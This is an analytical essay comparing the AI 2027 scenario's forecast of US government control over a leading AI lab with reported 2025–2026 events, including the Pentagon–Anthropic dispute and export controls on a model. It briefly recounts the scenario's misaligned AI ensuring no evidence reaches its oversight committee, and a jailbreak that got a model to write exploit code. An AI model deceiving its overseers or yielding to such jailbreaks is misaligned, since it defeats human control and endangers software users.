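# AI 2027's forecast of US government control over the leading AI lab

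## What AI 2027 predicted about the government and the leading lab

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander as their best guess at what would happen. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of wargame) and comments from more than 100 people, dozens of them experts. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would come next, and repeatedly scrapped the whole draft and started over. In the online version, they warn that everything after 2026 is much less grounded. Up to then, they could mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 of the scenario, AI begins to speed up AI research, and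 they think progress from there could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe.

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever US AI company is ahead. OpenBrain builds a series of systems, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and passes AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) during 2027. Over the same months the US government gains more control over the company through contract terms, staff vetting and plans for emergency powers, but never takes ownership of it. All but the first of these steps fall in 2027, the part of the forecast that its authors trust less. There is also no trend to extrapolate for how a president responds to AI that can hack, so the dates below are judgements about people and institutions.

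### From a contract to a committee

The first step comes in late 2026, when the Department of Defense quietly begins contracting OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. (In the current online text, the department is "scaling up" such contracts.) In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues specify an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible contract outside the usual procurement rules, with a high-priority rating. They are "not at all confident" of this detail and chose it for concreteness. OpenBrain's new obligations in February, May and October 2027 all come through this contract.

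In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February 2027. Officials care most about its hacking ability. A single copy is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands at once, which the Pentagon sees as a critical advantage. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer drafts a memo giving the president options from business as usual to a full takeover. The president defers to his advisers from the tech industry, who say that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the company's contract.

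They come too late to stop Chinese spies and hackers from stealing Agent-2's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House. Military and intelligence personnel then join the company's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival.

By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what follows. For now they focus on protecting algorithmic secrets, the know-how for building better models, which an employee can often pass on in conversation. OpenBrain's staff still work in a San Francisco office, go to parties and live with people from other AI companies. So the contract gives everyone who works on the company's models two months to get a security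 clearance, which is government permission to handle protected information, granted after a background check. Most employees get theirs in time. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their role or their job, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Their removal barely affects the company because Agent-3 already does so much of the work. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, goes undetected.

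In August the speed of AI research finally alarms the White House, which tightens export controls on chips, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees. The wiretaps expose the last spy. Officials also prepare for a threat to the American lead. They could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take the datacentres of the trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent. The Pentagon also draws up a plan to attack Chinese datacentres as a last resort.

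AI 2027 dates the clearances to May and the DPA plan to August. The plan targets OpenBrain's competitors for OpenBrain's benefit, and in August it is still only a plan. AI 2027 notes that carrying it out would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resisted.

AI 2027 predicts that government control will be tightest in October. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House also worries that OpenBrain itself is becoming too powerful. It expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees join company leaders in managing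 the firm. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off when employees protest. They tell the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now supplied the oversight it needed.

### Who knows

Until the leak, hardly anyone outside a small circle knows enough to object. AI 2027 estimates that in January 2027, not counting spies, 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. This group is made up of 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials, of whom 15 work at the White House and the rest at the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and two smaller agencies. It includes no one from Congress. Most other officials underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they have no access to the newest systems and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction. The UK isn't told either. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's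 AI Security Institute, the state body that tests them, before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, and it uses its best models internally.

OpenBrain has its own reasons for secrecy. It wants to use its computing power for research rather than products, and it can cite the danger of its models as a reason to keep them private. It does announce the Pentagon contract, and in July 2027 it declares that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3. But the public doesn't know about the best model at any given time, or about much of what the government is doing inside the company. AI 2027's short summary argues that this gap will matter more and more, because once AI does the research, a public that is a few months behind will be unaware of huge gains in capability.

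Alexander went further in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), which gives only his own views. He wrote that if events move this fast, there will be no time for a popular campaign or safety legislation, and the outcome will depend on company insiders. He acknowledged that the national security establishment could object too, but "it doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do".

### Two uses of the same power

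The scenario splits when the Oversight Committee decides what to do about Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, with the evidence still inconclusive and DeepCent only two months behind. Officials now share formal authority over the company, but they depend on its AI for information about what is happening, and their oversight is mostly formal approval. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which ensures that no evidence appears that would make the committee order a halt. By December cabinet members and military leaders are consulting Agent-5 directly. In 2030 the AI system that replaces Agent-5 wipes out humanity.

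In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down, and a version of the August plan goes into effect. OpenBrain has lost time by retreating to a safer model, so in November 2027 the president uses the DPA to in effect shut down the AGI projects of the five leading US competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. AI 2027 calls this "a form of soft nationalization". It avoids a legal fight because the rival executives agree to accept token payments and not to sue, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership. The committee grows to between five and ten executives and as many officials, including the president, and the whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. OpenBrain is still a business with shareholders. In February 2028 it is worth $10 trillion and starts buying car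 factories with a fraction of a percent of its equity.

AI 2027 does not recommend this path. Its authors wrote it after the race ending, to describe how they thought humans were most likely to stay in control from the same starting point.

### Why control without ownership

In AI 2027, OpenBrain could fight the government's terms but signs because the executive branch is basically the only actor that can stop it. AI 2027 treats Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to do so. The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors. The agreement helps OpenBrain in July 2027, when the trailing companies lobby for rules to hold it back and the president's support protects it.

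Security gives the government a practical reason to be inside the building. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, grades defences on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level 3 can hold off criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders. Level 4 holds off a standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency, and level 5 a top-priority one by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and around 1,000 people behind it. Dean's forecast for OpenBrain runs as follows:

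| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for model weights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Employees with access to the newest secrets | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Spies or coerced people among them | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dean thinks that commercial incentives will lead companies to reach level 3, but that reaching level 5 will probably require significant government support. He polled specialists at a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and 17 of 27 respondents thought that no AI company would reach level 5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Five disagreed.

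A second poll, of ten people in January 2025, fits the scenario less well. Respondents gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a theft of model weights within a month. If the government learned that China had stolen a model with top marks in hacking, they gave a 33% chance that it would intervene urgently enough to reach level 5 within six months. Dean slightly raised the first estimate, since officials in the scenario are already watching AI closely, and allowed twelve months for the second. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but even these specialists thought the quick official reaction that the 2027 sequence depends on was less likely than not.

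Hacking is the trigger in AI 2027 partly because Alexander expects AI to frighten governments with cyberattacks before bioterrorism. AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists. Dean forecasts that by August 2027 OpenBrain's AI could do as much hacking in a working day as a team of 250 top professionals, which helps explain the alarm that month. Another reason, clear from the February briefing, is that the Pentagon wants hacking ability for itself. The demonstration that scares officials therefore also shows them a capability they would lose by shutting the company down.

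The same consideration counts against nationalisation. In the story, tech leaders argue that nationalisation would kill the golden goose. They have an interest in the outcome, but the forecast requires only that a president find their argument persuasive. He can also get much of what he wants without nationalising the lab. Alexander expects "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI masters cyberwarfare, but he does not expect full nationalisation. He compares the AI companies' future position to that of uranium miners, whose product is too dangerous for the state to leave them alone.

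### Other expectations in 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had made a bolder forecast in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted a government-led AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The state would seem inattentive at first, as it had before Covid and the Second World War, and then act suddenly. Aschenbrenner didn't specify how the project would be organised, but he was sure that the US government would be "at the helm" and that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Espionage was a large part of his case. According to a summary by Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months and thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would become America's most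 important defence project.

AI 2027 warns of Chinese theft, as Aschenbrenner does, and gives nearly the same dates, but it differs on how governments behave. His officials see what is coming and take charge, while those in AI 2027 respond to one shock at a time and usually choose the mildest measure available. Something like the merger he predicts happens only in the slowdown ending, after the leak and the vote.

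Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that consolidating US computing power under one organisation would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The DPA plan in AI 2027 multiplies OpenBrain's computing power by 2.5. If the computing power behind the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, the rate in Epoch AI's analysis, that increase equals about eight months of growth. China trails by two months in the scenario. Government control would not make the project secure, however, because a national project would inherit American datacentres that rely on key components from Chinese factories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) includes a warning that an adversary could compromise many of them.

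Others who responded to Aschenbrenner expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government gains control through a growing set of legal and contractual powers without taking ownership. They thought an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, was unrealistic. The firms behind several frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, are worth more than $1 trillion each. Their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business, and they would resist a takeover in court and in Congress. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. If lesser measures could meet the government's security needs, it would have little reason to take over the labs. Proponents of soft nationalisation suggested measures such as resident inspectors, as at nuclear plants, and a joint management committee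 like the War Industries Board of the First World War.

OpenBrain's Oversight Committee is almost exactly that last device, so AI 2027 is much closer to this camp than to Aschenbrenner's. But "soft" measures can still give the government extensive control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that the DPA alone would let a president concentrate AGI development in one government project and deny everyone else computing power, which would have a similar effect to nationalisation without literally being nationalisation. Ownership is therefore a poor measure of government control. Better measures are who can overrule the chief executive and whether rival projects are still running.

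Other critics doubted that the government would do even as much as AI 2027 suggests. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, expected officials to be less alert to AI than they are in the scenario, and security to be worse. The AI 2027 team partly explained why China does not simply steal again. Through 2027 China is only two or three months behind, a theft takes time to prepare, and a second attempt would take far more resources than the first. The team was less sure about sabotage. It had assumed that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, and conceded that the story could change quite a bit if attackers had the advantage.

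Harms's two doubts, if correct, would change the forecast of government control in opposite ways. Less alert officials would take fewer of the steps, or take them later. Worse security would lead to more thefts, and military and intelligence staff first enter OpenBrain because of a theft, though this would require someone in Washington to find out about it.

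## From contracts to threats, April 2025 to March 2026

About seven weeks after AI 2027 appeared, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read it. In an extract in the newsletter Faster, Please!, Vance imagines waking up in a world with "no cybersecurity" and adds, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

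At least one senior official, Vance, was more alert than Harms had expected. He worried about hacking, among other things, as Alexander had predicted governments would. He was skeptical of a pause for much the same reason that the committee in AI 2027's race ending votes to continue. But one interview is weak evidence about the rest of the administration.

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both office work and combat operations. The trade publication Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department committed just under $2 million at the start and expected the work to finish by July 2026. On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier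 AI companies* gives the purpose as "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

These sums gave the Pentagon little financial leverage over the labs. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the maximum value of its contract was about 1% of a year's revenue.

In AI 2027, the Pentagon quietly contracts with one company in late 2026. It actually announced deals with four companies more than a year earlier. Some of this work predates the scenario, since US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The number of suppliers mattered more than the dates, because the Pentagon could manage without one of them.

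### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

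*All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, explains why the restrictions go beyond existing law. US agencies may buy data about Americans from private companies and, with an exception for some phone location records, analyse it as they like. Until now the main obstacle has been the cost of reading it all, and AI removes that obstacle. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it leaves "appropriate" undefined, and the department can rewrite it at any time. A company that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore agreeing in part to whatever the department later decides to permit itself.

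On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Relations with Anthropic worsened because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

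Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier is a security danger, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

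Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, the first of a US company, and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael was still emailing contract language to Amodei, writing "I think we are very close here."

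By then OpenAI had taken Anthropic's place. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle with the Pentagon and said that it protected against the same two uses. The guest post on *Astral Codex Ten* disputes this because the published wording allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI had also given an assurance that its models would run only in the cloud, but the post argues that this does not rule out autonomous weapons, since an AI in a datacentre can steer a drone just as a remote pilot can. The post's analysis is anonymous and based only on excerpts of the contract. OpenAI said that its own technical safeguards and staff would add further protection.

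AI 2027 correctly predicted that the government would be willing to use its power, but was wrong about the purpose. In the scenario, OpenBrain's contract is meant to keep secrets from China. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted control over how it could use a model it already had. Anthropic refused, and the president responded on social media.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two procurement laws. The suit in California also challenged the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. Judge Rita Lin blocked all of these measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The procurement law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the military has installed it, and the government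 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, and added that the department was free to buy AI from other companies.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the measure while the case continued, citing the dangers of judicial interference during "an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires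 no bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the department will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. One of Anthropic's two designations is gone, and the other remains in force. A president who wants to pressure a lab can therefore use the 2018 law instead of the one that failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

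Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

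The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The only brief supporting the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the military's business but may not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

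This argument is about who has the final say, which nationalisation would also settle. Yet none of Hegseth's threats involved ownership. Even at the height of the dispute, he turned to contract terms, exclusion and the DPA, much as proponents of soft nationalisation had expected. He failed to overrule Anthropic's chief executive, and the company kept both restrictions, though it lost a customer.

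### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth chose the designation over the DPA, so neither court had to rule on whether he could have used the DPA as he had threatened. The DPA dates from the Korean War. It lets the president issue priority orders, which oblige a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other work. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave OpenBrain's contract a rating from this system. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but to control a civilian market he must first find that the goods are scarce and essential to national defence.

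The DPA also gives the government power to collect information from industry. President Biden relied on this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and in January 2024 his administration said it was using it to make developers of the most powerful systems report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Most of the DPA's powers are temporary. The extension Congress passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025, so using them in 2027 depends on Congress having renewed them.

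If Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its two restrictions, either side might have won the resulting dispute. The order would have required no engineering, because the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the department did with the model. But the regulations on priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's terms for the military had always included these two restrictions. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already waived other restrictions for the department, which suggests that its terms were negotiable. Thayer's point about a private veto would also apply here.

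An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. The same regulations let a company decline to make something it does not normally supply, and a model trained to the Pentagon's specification is arguably a new product. Anthropic could also have objected on free-speech grounds to rewriting the principles it trains into Claude. In practice, the order would also have relied on Anthropic to do the retraining, though the government told Lin's court that it could not trust the company "to ensure the integrity of its models".

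The penalties may also have made the DPA less attractive. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine is small compared with the billions of dollars in 2026 revenue that Anthropic feared losing if all the measures against it stood.

The scenario's DPA plan would give rivals' datacentres to OpenBrain. The DPA's allocation power covers services and facilities, so an order making a cloud company serve OpenBrain first is at least close to the wording of the law. OpenBrain could even place such orders itself, because a contractor with a priority rating can pass it on to suppliers for the goods it needs. Taking the datacentres outright would be harder, because the president's power to requisition property under the DPA lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during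 the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

A president could therefore probably redirect some of the rivals' computing power for a time, but would struggle to close their AGI projects and sell their computers without their consent. AI 2027 is realistic on this point, since the rivals in its slowdown ending agree not to sue. The Washington ruling suggests that judges may defer more to the president on AI than the scenario assumes, but it concerned whom the Pentagon buys from, and choosing suppliers intrudes on a company much less than taking its datacentres.

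### A slower clock and a closer race

In early 2026, AI 2027's authors checked their predictions for 2025. Their organisation, AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but the authors trust that figure less because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while company valuations and the speed-up of AI research from AI tools were behind.

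These figures can be turned into new dates. AI 2027 puts the security clearances in May 2027, 25 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, 25 months of progress takes about 33 months, which leads to January 2028. At 65% it takes about 38 months, which leads to June 2028. The same calculation for the later steps gives:

| Step | AI 2027 | At 75% pace | At 65% pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearances for staff | May 2027 | January 2028 | June 2028 |
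| Plan to use the DPA on rivals | August 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| Oversight Committee | October 2027 | August 2028 | February 2029 |

The calculation assumes that the pace of 2025 continues. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they put the scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Slower AI progress delays only the part of the forecast that depends on what AI can do. Election dates are fixed, so at 65% of the forecast pace, the Oversight Committee would arrive a few weeks after a new presidential term begins in January 2029. Officials have also acted before the technology reached the level in the scenario. The Pentagon signed its contracts early, and Hegseth threatened to use the DPA over a model far weaker than Agent-3, 18 months before the scenario's White House draws up its plan.

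AI 2027 placed OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project's grading now puts the gap between the top US companies at zero to two months. With rivals that close, the Pentagon could replace Anthropic within hours, so it could credibly threaten to exclude the company and had less need to compel it. A close race also weakens the case for the DPA plan, since a president would have to choose which of several nearly equal companies should receive the others' computers.

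## The government restricts models and chooses their users, April to August 2026

In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, and its hacking ability makes AI a higher priority for the president. Something similar happened ten months earlier, on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this general-purpose model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.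 The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, because attackers could also use its ability to find software vulnerabilities and the company did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities and could not check and patch them as fast as the model found them.

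Officials wanted to use Mythos and worried about who else might get it. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, but DW quotes him calling Mythos "a separate national security moment". Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that agencies across the government were pressing for access and that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, was already using the model. The White House began drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation. The Miami Herald reported in early May that the White House also resisted Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to dozens more companies. Anthropic did add about 150 organisations on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed weeks of work with the government and others.

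The White House had also begun to consider vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described options ranging from a formal government review to early access without any power to block a release. President Trump chose something close to the early-access option. His executive order of 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which labs would submit powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

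AI 2027 correctly predicted that hacking would get the White House's attention, but this happened earlier than it forecast, even though AI progress as a whole had run behind its schedule. Steps that depend mainly on hacking may therefore come sooner than the overall pace suggests. In the scenario, the president responds to Agent-2 with security requirements meant to stop China from stealing it, but officials in 2026 were at least as worried about what customers might do with a model that its maker had sold them.

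### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic had set these to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to get anything dangerous.

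Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday 12 June and that the president agreed with him.

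At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. It covered all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign, so the order would have applied to an engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic did not explain in its public statements how it applied the order to its own staff.

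Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours it cut off everyone, Americans included.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said that it made Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes later tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried, including one of its smallest, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the fix. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but the government's letter lacked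 the details outsiders would have needed to check Sacks's account.

Some observers suspected that the order to Anthropic was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. But two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model too, which makes revenge less likely to be the whole explanation. Even so, this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic had received.

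Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in exchange Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

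Anthropic's own account is more specific. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. It promised to:

- give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response
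- set aside computing power for government testing and research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic had already started some of this work. None of it involved checking users' nationality, and Fable 5 came back for customers worldwide. The government therefore seems to have used the bar on foreigners, the means available to it, to get better safeguards and an earlier look at models.

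### How a licence rule stops a product

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Regulations based on that law let the department tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

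If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Under this "deemed export" rule, export law could apply even inside Anthropic's own offices. Because of this rule, and because anyone could use the product over the internet, the restriction on foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone.

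Anthropic's shareholders still owned the company, and the company still owned the models, but it couldn't sell them until Commerce agreed. Such a rule requires much less of the government than a DPA order to retrain Claude would, because the company only has to stop selling. In AI 2027, by contrast, the government works through a contract that OpenBrain has to sign.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One lets the government impose "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

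A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model weights. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. The government could reply that foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, known as distillation. According to the essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, the reply is weak because the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

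Rozenshtein was less critical of the government. He thought the framework was at least plausible, and clearly stronger than the supply-chain designation. In his view, the model weights fit the definition of controlled technology well, and individual answers might fit too if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

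A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A president who wants concessions from a lab may therefore need only a legal theory that lasts a few weeks while the lab's best product is off the market, even if that theory would not survive in court.

### Approved users

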